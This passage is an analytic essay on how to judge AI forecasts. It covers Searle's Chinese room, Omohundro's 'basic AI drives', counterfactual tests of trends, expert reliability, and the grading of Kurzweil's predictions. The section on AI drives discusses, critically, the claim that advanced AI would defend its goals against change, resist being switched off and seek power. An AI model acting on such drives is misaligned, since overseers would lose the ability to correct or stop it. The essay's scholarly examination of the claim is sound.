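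They use the same shift as proof of the first prediction, but it is much weaker evidence for that one, because researchers could have abandoned symbolic programs without help from philosophers. The prediction is also only that progress "may help", so a grader following Kent's rule would refuse to score it.

The third prediction is about an imaginary race between two teams trying to build an AI that will pass the Turing test, one by programming ordinary computers and the other by assembling brain-like parts. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine could truly understand anything. Predicting who wins requires the further premise that, in the wording of Armstrong's blog version, *AI prediction case study 3*, it is harder to simulate understanding without possessing it. The people who extracted the prediction added that premise themselves. Searle's thought experiment begins with a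 program that simulates understanding perfectly, so he didn't need the premise and might well have rejected it.

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala drew a different prediction from the same source. They wrote that the project based on modified human brains would be more likely to produce an intelligence that seemed conscious, because it is easier to seem conscious when one is. Seeming conscious is different from passing the Turing test. If two of the same authors can extract different predictions from one argument, an extracted prediction reflects the extractor's interpretation as well as the original author's views.

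Armstrong and colleagues reply that an author's disagreement with an extracted prediction is no reason to discard it. They want to get testable claims from a large literature that would otherwise be useless for prediction. In a comment on *Journalist’s piece about predicting AI*, Armstrong added that he had extracted the best he could from Searle's argument and was not praising Searle.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because someone who already knew that symbolic AI had failed would be tempted to find a prediction of that failure in Searle's text. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 3* pointed out that Searle's argument applies to every possible program, symbolic or otherwise. The commenter argued that symbolic AI failed because nobody could write down all of common knowledge or search through its consequences fast enough, and that Searle never mentioned either difficulty. Armstrong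 answered that he had never called the predictions good, only said that they were there, and that Searle's criticism of misleading labels was cogent.

This is a reasonable defense of extraction as a way to find things worth testing, but it does little to support the two "correct" verdicts. The extractors wrote the second prediction decades after 1980, by which time they knew what had become of symbolic AI, so its success is poor evidence of Searle's foresight. The third prediction is the better test because its outcome was still open when they wrote it.

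Later evidence fits the second prediction so far. By 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, large language models could write poems and college-level essays and pass exams that screen applicants to graduate schools. GPT-4.5 also passed for human in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, though Temtsin and colleagues dispute that this meets Turing's test. Such models learn from text rather than from concepts written out by hand as symbols. Because "will not succeed" has no deadline, a later symbolic system could still prove the prediction wrong.

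It is less clear which of the two imaginary teams built GPT-4.5. The model runs on ordinary digital chips, so it seems to be the first team's work. But it is also an artificial neural network, a design loosely inspired by the brain, so a defender of the prediction could credit it to the second. Searle's argument supports the first classification, since a simulated network is still a program. On that reading, the team that was supposed to be at a disadvantage has done well. The prediction still can't be strictly judged, because no team with brain-like components and similar resources has competed.

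The premise that the extractors added is less convincing now, though. People who agree with Searle that language models understand nothing have to accept that a machine can imitate understanding for five minutes without having any, while people who think the models do understand have already rejected his view of programs. "Too early to judge" is still defensible, but the prediction looks less likely than it did in 2014.

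### Hidden assumptions: the case of the "AI drives"

After extracting a testable claim from an argument's conclusion, the next step is to look for hidden assumptions, the unstated premises that the prediction needs in order to follow from the argument. Finding them shows where two sides really disagree. Lucas's argument, for instance, assumes that a real computer program behaves more like an idealized formal system, which has instantly proved everything its rules allow, than like a human being. Real programs and people both fall short of that ideal. Armstrong and Sotala add that nobody has written down a Gödel sentence for a human, so nobody knows whether a human would recognize their own as true.

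They also warn that a critic can add so many qualifications that the prediction becomes "a hundred page mess". The time to stop is when most people on both sides agree that their dispute is over the listed assumptions.

The longest worked example is a claim by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that certain "drives" will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of his examples is a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. It improves itself to play better. It restates its goal as a utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the machine values it, and then defends that function against change. It also protects itself, because it can't win games if it is switched off, and acquires resources and power.

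Armstrong and colleagues divide this into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design *could* end up with such drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely *would*. They consider the weak claim almost certainly true. Omohundro describes a path on which every step makes the machine better at its goal, so nothing in its original programming would stop it. The strong claim needs at least four further premises:

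1. Superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from many humans, or else humans raised to superintelligence would develop the drives too.
2. For an AI, the benefits of being hard to exploit outweigh the costs of becoming an expected utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.
3. Realistic AIs with utility functions are similar enough for one general claim to hold for almost all of them.
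4. The drives would be so strong that an AI would sacrifice anything else to its goals.

The first premise is needed because people are possible counterexamples. Many people show no such drives. They turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. If AIs could have any motivation that a human can have, then some AIs might not show these drives either.

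A commenter on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 5* thought this unfair to Omohundro. The commenter argued that humans learn slowly, die early and care much less about the distant future than about the present, so self-improvement often isn't worth it to them. Someone who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, like someone who spends hard-earned money on a trip to Tahiti. The objection is good, but it doesn't remove the first premise. It gives a reason to believe the premise's second half, that people without these limits would develop the drives, and the two sides would need to investigate that claim.

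Omohundro's case for the second premise relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Armstrong and colleagues take the theorem to show that others can exploit any agent whose choices do not fit a utility function. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap. If it starts with A, a trader can swap it C, then B, then A again, and the agent ends up with what it started with, minus three pennies.

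The agent might still not reform itself. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing power, so a real machine could get only part of the benefit. The agent might also resist becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer sacrifices any values that were left out of its utility function. The losses from being less than fully rational may be small in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but few repeat the same cycle of losing trades until they are penniless. Finally, a group of agents might agree to stay less than fully rational for the sake of cohesion. The pressure to reform is greatest in a competitive environment, where others would exploit the weakness.

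The third and fourth premises matter because calling a machine a "utility maximizer" does not by itself limit how it might behave. Any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, and a machine that never moves maximizes one that rewards staying still. General claims about maximizers hold mainly for those with fairly simple goals. Armstrong and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect such goals, since most of the goals people had proposed for AIs were simple and human morality would be hard to encode. But they point out that this expectation is also an assumption.

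They also suggest reading Omohundro's account as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves. A designer could then explain how a particular AI would differ from the model and whether that makes the AI safer. Read this way, the account can be useful even if no real machine fits it, but it no longer predicts what most machines will do.

The paper offers one more piece of evidence for Omohundro's thesis and for the related thesis that AIs will be dangerous unless people program them exceptionally well. Critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and each time the defenders found a flaw. If experts keep producing bad counterarguments, the next one is probably bad too. This is weak support, as Armstrong and colleagues partly acknowledge, and it is weaker still because the defenders themselves judged the counterarguments.

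One well-documented case of an AI system from 2025 or 2026 seeking resources or resisting shutdown to serve some other goal, without being instructed to do so, would confirm the weak claim. Confirming the strong claim would also require a count of the systems that didn't behave this way, however many such cases were found.

Even a count would be hard to interpret. Developers train current language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which probably qualifies as explicit counteraction. A well-behaved model is therefore not a counterexample to Omohundro's claim, and he could also object that the model was not "sufficiently advanced". To test the strong claim, researchers would have to specify in advance how advanced a system must be and compare many designs with and without countermeasures.

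The premise that an AI will have a simple goal looks less secure than it did in 2014. Language models pick up much of their behavior from human writing, and nobody gives them a single simple goal like winning at chess. Further training that rewards a model for completing tasks may push it back towards simple goals, so the doubt applies to some systems more than others. The 2014 verdict that the weak claim is solid and the strong claim is unproven still seems right.

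### Testing a trend by changing history

Hidden assumptions are harder to find when a prediction only extends a trend, because there is no chain of reasoning to inspect. For these cases, Armstrong devised the counterfactual resiliency test, described in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012). To apply it, one considers whether the claimed pattern would still have held if history had gone somewhat differently.

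A model takes some past trends as inputs and produces a prediction. The tester imagines a plausible change to history that would alter the inputs, and hence the prediction, but not the real outcome, or one that would alter the outcome but not the inputs. The tester may change anything that the model ignores. If either kind of change is easy to find, that gives reason to doubt the model.

Armstrong's practice case is the claim that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517, whatever happened elsewhere. If an asteroid had hit the English Channel after 1517, Luther would still have published his theses, but the West would not have gone on to dominate. If Luther had instead appeared in 1217 and the Church had ignored or burned him, the claim would put Western dominance three centuries earlier, even though the rest of history would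 have changed little. Someone defending the claim will reveal two hidden assumptions when he objects that he obviously meant to exclude asteroids and that Luther needed printing presses and literate readers.

The economist Robin Hanson modelled the growth of human brains, hunting, agriculture and industry as a series of accelerations in economic growth. He used their timing and growth rates to predict that growth would accelerate again about three centuries after the industrial revolution, and that the economy would then double every week or two. He argued that only AI or emulations of human brains could plausibly produce such growth.

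Armstrong concluded that the model fails because he found its inputs easy to change and could also change the outcome without changing the inputs. A different climate could have confined people to hunting for much longer. Hundreds of domesticable species, instead of the thirty or forty that existed, could have let farming start earlier. The ancient Greeks might have begun to industrialize, or Europe might have lacked coal. Even with the same inputs, if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice, and working emulations might have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s.

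Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns fares worse because it covers the whole history of life as well as technology. Meteor strikes or nearby gamma-ray bursts could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and the prehistoric Toba eruption could have killed every human. Armstrong and colleagues call the law "almost certainly in error" and treat it as a literary device. They judge a version restricted to modern computing much more favorably, and that version supports many of Kurzweil's forecasts for specific dates.

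Moore's law passed the test. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, or that nobody had discovered photolithography, the technique for printing circuits onto chips. He could not see the trend clearly breaking in either case. It had already survived several changes of technology. The test did reveal one likely hidden assumption, a market economy, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

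Readers of the 2012 post questioned whether anyone can tell a plausible alternative history from an implausible one. Several argued that the Greeks could not have industrialized, noting that Britain had cheap coal and mines that needed pumping, and that earlier iron was too expensive and brittle for boilers. One commenter wrote that if the plausibility of a counterfactual comes down to "I said so", then so does the whole argument.

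Armstrong answered that the defender of a model must then give up the model, show that it does not allow the imagined history, or show that the change would not have had the claimed effect. Any of these advances the discussion more than trading impressions of the model. Armstrong and Sotala likewise say that the test is meant to find points of disagreement rather than to rule models out. The belief that Protestantism was both a fluke and essential to industrialization contradicts Hanson's model, but the test does not show which is wrong. The entry *Counterfactual resiliency* on LessWrong, the forum where Armstrong published the test, makes the stronger claim that a model that fails it "must be flawed".

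Another reader asked how much the changes would matter. If the Greeks had industrialized two thousand years early, the gap between farming and industry would have shrunk from about 12,000 years to 10,000. The reader guessed that this would move Hanson's forecast by perhaps a decade, well within its margin of error. Armstrong maintained that different starting times and growth rates were enough to break the model, but his post contains no calculation. Anyone who uses the test on a numerical model should rerun the model with the altered inputs and report how far the forecast moves.

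Moore's law may also have faced an easier test. One reader complained that Armstrong used disasters against the other two models but not against this one. He replied that he had tested each model only against the kinds of events it was already supposed to have withstood. Kurzweil's model covers a history full of extinctions, so one more should not break it. The fair equivalent for Moore's law was an economic crisis, and real crises had not stopped the trend.

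A trend can pass this test because nobody understands it well enough to think of a way to break it. Armstrong half admits this when he writes that some trivial change might have derailed Moore's law, but "we just don't know what". One commenter on his post suggested a possible cause he had not considered: chip makers use Moore's law as a road map and work to keep up with it. Another asked why, in that case, they didn't plan to double every month. Physical and economic limits must matter as well, and a forecaster who wants to extend the trend has to find out where they lie.

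## Judging predictors before the outcome is known: expert reliability, 2012 to 2016

A grader who has extracted a claim and identified its assumptions usually finds that some rest only on someone's judgement, such as the belief that processing power is all that human-level AI still needs. Readers need some idea of how far to trust that judgement long before they can check the forecast. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reviewed psychologists' findings on when experts deserve trust, and then analyzed 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. They concluded, among other things, that experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's, but this conclusion was later found to come from a misread spreadsheet.

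### When experience makes an expert

By the early 1990s, psychologists who studied judgement had found that experts made serious errors, while cognitive scientists had found them better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that the two groups had studied different professions. The first had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, and the second people in stable subjects such as physics. He listed the features of a task that are associated with good and poor expert performance. The last column below applies his list to forecasting the date of human-level AI.

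| Good performance | Poor performance | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli (the evidence stays the same) | Changing stimuli | Poor |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behavior | Unclear |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on the stimuli | Poor |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Poor |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Good |
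| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Poor |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Poor |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mostly poor |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Depends on the forecaster |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Poor |

Armstrong and colleagues summarize this research as showing that the quality of expert performance depends mainly on the nature of the task. Shanteau's own theory gives the task a somewhat smaller role, as one of five components of competence, along with knowledge of the subject, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies. Someone who knows nothing about AI will not forecast it well, however favorable the task. But someone who has the other four components can still forecast badly if the task is unfavorable, and Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature of AI forecasting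 that is clearly favorable, which is that people expect forecasters to make errors.

Feedback matters most in judging whether an expert is reliable. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in intensive care who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses saw many infants, and the tests then showed them whether they had been right. Kahneman had spent his career documenting bad intuitions and Klein studying good ones, but they agreed that an intuition is worth trusting only if the environment is predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also say that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback.

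An AI researcher gets plenty of feedback on her programs but, unlike Brier's weather forecasters, hardly any on the dates she predicts. She also can't practice making such predictions, whereas chess masters spend about a decade of serious play learning the 50,000 to 100,000 patterns they recognize at sight.

Her confidence doesn't help readers much either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

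Forecasters can make a question more decomposable by splitting it into parts. "When will human-level AI arrive?" becomes how much computing a dollar will buy in 2040, how much computing such a machine needs, and what else it needs. Past data can inform the first part, which confines the guesswork to the other two. Forecasters can also make interim predictions that can be checked sooner, as members of later scored panels did. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprisingly large number of predictors did nothing like this and simply reported a feeling.

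Another way to improve on an expert's intuition is to replace it with a formula. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models almost always beat the clinicians they were based on, because a formula, unlike a person, judges the same case the same way every time. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest asking AI experts for a simple model and using its output instead of their direct guess. This should remove the inconsistency, but the model would still contain the expert's mistaken assumptions. Goldberg could check his models against independent diagnoses of 861 patients, but nobody has equivalent data for human-level AI.

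### Effort, insight and the name on the page

The reliability of even a well-decomposed forecast depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", where enough labor and money will reach the goal, from "insight", which requires a new idea. People predict grind fairly well, at least when the project isn't their own. Release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, although making a game takes a lot of creative work. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859 and still unproven when Armstrong and Sotala wrote. Yet they know exactly what they are trying to prove, while forecasters don't know which new ideas AI needs, if it needs any. The date would be easier to estimate if any of several ideas would do, but a forecaster needs a reason to believe that.

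Forecasts based on grind are better only if grind is enough to produce AI, and the many predictors who argue from Moore's law to a date for AI often don't show that it is. Armstrong and Sotala think that proposals to scan and simulate a human brain are among the few that show this convincingly. A reader can ask of any other forecast what, by the forecaster's own account, nobody yet knows how to do, however much money they spend.

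An expert's training may justify some trust where her argument has a gap. Non-experts, such as journalists or famous physicists, lack that training, so readers have to judge their predictions by the arguments alone. This is hard because of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone impressive in one way is impressive in others. Armstrong and Sotala advise reading non-experts' predictions without knowing who wrote them. If that is impossible, they suggest imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking whether the prediction becomes any more or less convincing.

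### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

To see how predictors had done in practice, Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contained 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, and 95 of them gave a timeline for human-level AI. Some predictors had named a year and others a range. Some meant a machine slightly below human level, and others a superintelligence. Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, gives these rules:

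- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year.
- If the predictor gave a range, he used its midpoint, rounded down.
- If the source collected several experts' opinions, he used the median expert's date.
- If the only date was for partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used it without adjustment, because there were few of either and about as many of one as of the other.

The rules still left him with judgement calls, since "within thirty years" can mean a range or an end date. He published a copy of the data without his estimates and invited other people to choose their rules in advance and then make their own estimates. One entry was his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

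Seven of the 95 predicted dates were after 2100. Excluding those, the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was still 26 years. Part of that spread arises because the predictions were made in different years. If one person said "twenty years from now" in 1970 and another said it in 2010, their predicted dates would be forty years apart even though they agreed about how long the work would take. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so this can't account for all of the spread.

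Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were written. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work look important but too far off for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong's rules may have added to the cluster, because they treat "within forty years" as a range and convert it to twenty years.

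The data did not support another popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, in which people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictors chose a date within five years of their expected death.

### The same sentences under a second coding

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later coded the statements differently, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. The researchers took one or both of two years from each statement. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year in which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year in which it implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maximum improbable year of 2080 and no minimum probable year.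 "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both.

The difference from Armstrong's method shows up in two sentences that sound almost alike. Suppose somebody said each of them in 2000.

| Statement in 2000 | Armstrong's "median" | Maximum improbable year | Minimum probable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will come in about 100 years" | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 |
| "AI will come within about 100 years" | 2050 as a range, 2100 as an end date | None | 2100 |

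If Armstrong reads the second sentence as a range, the word "within" moves the prediction by fifty years, which the speaker probably didn't intend. The second coding puts both at 2100 and records the difference by leaving one cell empty. But its minimum probable years are only upper limits on when people think AI becomes likely. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minimum probable year of 3000, although he may expect it within decades. Someone who thinks AI is likely by 2020 will also say yes if asked about 2060, and will go into the data as 2060.

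The group's median date varied by only seven years across the codings: it was 2030 under Armstrong's coding, 2033 for the maximum improbable year and 2037 for the minimum probable year. The means ranged from 2040 to 2067, but a few extreme dates heavily influence them.

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, adding some predictions it knew were missing but removing enough others to cut the total from 95 to 65. It removed duplicates, predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. It also removed survey summaries, because the median of a survey differs from one person's public statement, and data collected in a biased way. For example, several entries were listed as "70 years" because people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never, and only the first answer had been recorded as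 a prediction. After the cleaning, the median of Armstrong's dates was still 2030, and the mean had moved from 2040 to 2046.

### Michie's survey, and who speaks in public

The largest early collection of opinions, a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, had almost no weight in the original database. Donald Michie published the poll in 1973. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran it himself, and his paper contains little detail about the method. Sixty-three people estimated how long it would take to reach human-level AI. None chose five years, one chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty.

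Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to have counted Michie's whole survey as one prediction, with no more weight than a single journalist's guess. It also had an entry for a survey reported by Firschein and Coles, which Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, identified as an accidental duplicate of Michie's. Apart from these two entries, she found only eleven predictions from before 1980.

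The 63 answers to Michie's poll look quite different from the public statements of the period. Nearly three quarters of his respondents chose fifty years or more, whereas all six pre-1980 predictions in the edited dataset put AI less than thirty years ahead. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, Stuart Armstrong sorted the rest of the database into Michie's five categories and found the poll clearly more pessimistic. He offered this as a single data point for the idea that experts who volunteer predictions are more optimistic than their colleagues.

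Grace concluded that AI researchers had not said "twenty years" every year since Dartmouth. She noted that the answer options were coarse, so people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The fifty-year date, 2022, passed without human-level AI. Taken literally, 37 of the 63 answers were too early, and the other 26 correctly predicted a longer wait.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests why public predictions might favor early dates. People tend to say what they think others don't already believe, and someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. The way people collect predictions can add to this bias. If ten authors write books about life in 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a researcher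 who collects the books will find only the early dates.

People can answer a survey without having an exciting claim to make, so surveys should suffer less from this bias. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups, about half the surveys gave later medians and the rest roughly matched. AI Impacts very roughly estimated the bias at less than a decade. Surveys can still attract unusual people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to measure that effect in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, among the 2,778 researchers who answered their questions in October 2023.

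### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts had seemed especially damaging. Of 62 "expert" predictions, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). The graphs for the two groups were almost identical. The 2014 paper repeated the finding, with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. If training made no difference to what people predicted, experts and non-experts were probably all guessing in the same way.

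Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column identifying experts. AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the data had eight columns for how the predictor had reached the date, with headings such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same sizes as Armstrong and Sotala's two groups. Sotala agreed that someone must have mistaken the column for a list of experts.

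The "expert" label seems to have meant that a prediction relied on expert intuition. It covered experts who gave no further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore classed as a "non-expert". Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI, were in that group, while the journalist Brad Darrach was among the "experts". Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were in both groups, because they had made several predictions and given reasons for only some of them. Repeated names accounted for only a little over 10% of the data, so they can't fully explain the resemblance between the groups. But we can learn very little about expertise by comparing groups this mixed.

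Sotala wrote in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about how he had coded the data had led to a flawed conclusion in their paper. He was embarrassed by the error but proud that they had published the data, which allowed Grace to find it. He still held the broader view that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictors' occupations. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level AI.

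| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ. AGI researchers look much like futurists, while people outside all three fields expect a far longer wait. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages are consistent with counts of only 7 out of 13 for the AGI researchers and 6 out of 22 for the other AI researchers. If these two groups had the same tendency, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in nine.

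Even a real gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers would not show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may know something their colleagues don't. Or, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues, people who already believe human-level AI is close may be more likely to choose to work on it. Among predictions made since 2000, the median minimum probable year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats that difference of about two decades as a rough upper limit on the bias between the two groups, and accepts that expertise could explain some or all of the gap.

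### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

We can learn little from averages, but judging individual predictors by their credentials and the care they take can also be badly misleading. The Dartmouth proposal and Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field are two examples.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer studying AI at Dartmouth College. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer.

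Few people could have been better qualified. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had designed the IBM 701 computer. They had years of feedback about what computers could do. In their proposal, the four divided the problem into parts, built on earlier results and recognized that trying every possibility was too inefficient. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they were implicitly taking the outside view, judging this problem by the many hard ones they had already solved by starting with simple models. Nobody yet knew that parsing English would be much harder for a machine than calculations that few humans could do. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so their optimism also depended on most of the brain's processing being unnecessary.

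Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions "very wrong" and say that all the tasks proved much harder than the proposal claimed. A strict grader might hesitate to agree, because "a significant advance" on one problem out of four is a vague and fairly modest promise. The predictions clearly fail only if one reads the proposal to mean that the problems were nearly within reach, as its confident tone implies.

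Dreyfus, the outsider, predicted in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. He noticed that AI projects tended to begin with quick successes and grand claims, then run into unexpected difficulties. He also explained why programs would struggle with ambiguous language and context. But he overreached when he wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues note, digital computers could beat every human at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

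Dreyfus also took the outside view, but he compared AI research with its own earlier disappointments, while the Dartmouth group compared it with problems they had already solved. In 1965 a reader had little reason to prefer his comparison. Armstrong and colleagues find only weak signs of quality in his paper, such as his knowledge of the research of his time and his willingness to make claims that events could refute.

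A commenter on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2* argued that there was nothing to learn from Dreyfus, because he always answered "never", which made him no more than a baseline, and one success did not make him a good forecaster. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had been right in 1965, for mostly the right reasons, when most experts disagreed. Armstrong said he was asking how those experts could have recognized this.

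The commenter is right about Dreyfus as a forecaster. Anyone who keeps saying "not in the next ten years" will be right until the decade when the predicted event happens. Dreyfus's specific claims about ambiguity and context are better evidence of insight, because someone who simply rejects every prediction has no need to make them.

### What remains of the case against expert dates

Sotala listed three lines of evidence, which vary in strength, that the spreadsheet error had not affected: the psychology of expertise, the record of failed predictions, and disagreement among the experts.

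The argument from psychology holds up best. Experts and outsiders alike get almost no feedback on their forecasts of human-level AI. This is a reason to distrust unexplained dates from either group equally, but it can't show that a given date is wrong.

By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed. Because human-level AI had not arrived, every prediction that had come due had failed, and those with later dates could not yet have failed. The 15 failures show that some people were much too optimistic, mostly before the 1990s, but not that the field as a whole was. Michie's poll suggests that it wasn't.

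Armstrong and Sotala treated disagreement as strong evidence of poor prediction, since gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Two people who name dates fifty years apart can't both be close, and at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. For a whole group,

average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average date − true date)²

The second term can't be negative. So if everyone is predicting the date of the same event, a standard deviation of 26 years means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) will be at least 26 years, whenever AI arrives.

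But this is a fact about the group. Suppose five experts predict human-level AI in 2030, 2045, 2060, 2075 and 2090, and it arrives in 2045. One of them is exactly right and another is 45 years off, but you couldn't have told from the spread which was which. If all five had said 2030, they would have agreed completely and all been wrong by 15 years.

Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because predictors had different machines in mind and Armstrong's coding did not adjust for that. A median date also leaves out how unsure the predictor was. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 also gives even odds that it will come later, so she has not made a twenty-year error if it arrives in 2060.

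The spread in experts' predicted dates is a good reason not to plan around any one expert's date, but it doesn't justify dismissing a forecaster who has a tested model or a good record. Armstrong and Sotala suggest favoring experts who make clear, falsifiable predictions, stay close to the evidence and are not too attached to one theory, though they concede that judging these qualities is subjective. A track record is less subjective, but a forecaster has one only after the dates of some forecasts have passed.

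## Grading old forecasts once their dates have passed

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. After 2009 ended, he announced that 102 of his 108 predictions for that year were right. Volunteers who later graded the same book thought fewer than half were. The gap is wide largely because graders must decide where one prediction ends and the next begins, how late an event may be and still count, and how many people must own something before it is "common".

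### A grading that others can repeat

Armstrong organized the volunteers and described the method in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). It would work for most books of old forecasts:

1. Split the text into single statements. Armstrong got 172 from Kurzweil's predictions for 2009.
2. Fix a scale. His had five points: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.
3. Fix the place and the date. Raters judged the United States, and a statement counted as true if it was true by 2011. Armstrong allowed the two extra years because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format.
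4. Tell raters how to read loose words. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by "routinely", give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity, and judge each statement apart from its neighbors.
5. Give each rater the statements in a different random order, so that people who stop early have graded a random sample and not just the opening pages.
6. Have the raters work independently, and publish every rating so that others can check how far they agree.

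Eighteen people volunteered to grade the statements, and nine did. One graded all 172, while the least active graded ten. Together, the nine made 531 assessments, about three per statement.

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

Armstrong and colleagues add the top two rows and report a success rate of 42% (43% before rounding). Counting only "true" gives 27%, and leaving undecided assessments out of the total gives 48%, so a grader can change Kurzweil's score by about 20 percentage points without changing any verdicts. One person made nearly a third of the assessments, which could have skewed the result, but the shares hardly changed when Armstrong weighted all nine raters equally.

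A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded much more harshly, rating 30% of statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to grade, and most statements got only one verdict. Armstrong had also left out the rule about ignoring neighboring statements, so some volunteers may have let one failed prediction count against the sentences around it. He reasonably trusts this result less, but it shows how much a score can depend on who grades and under what rules.

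### How Kurzweil got 86%

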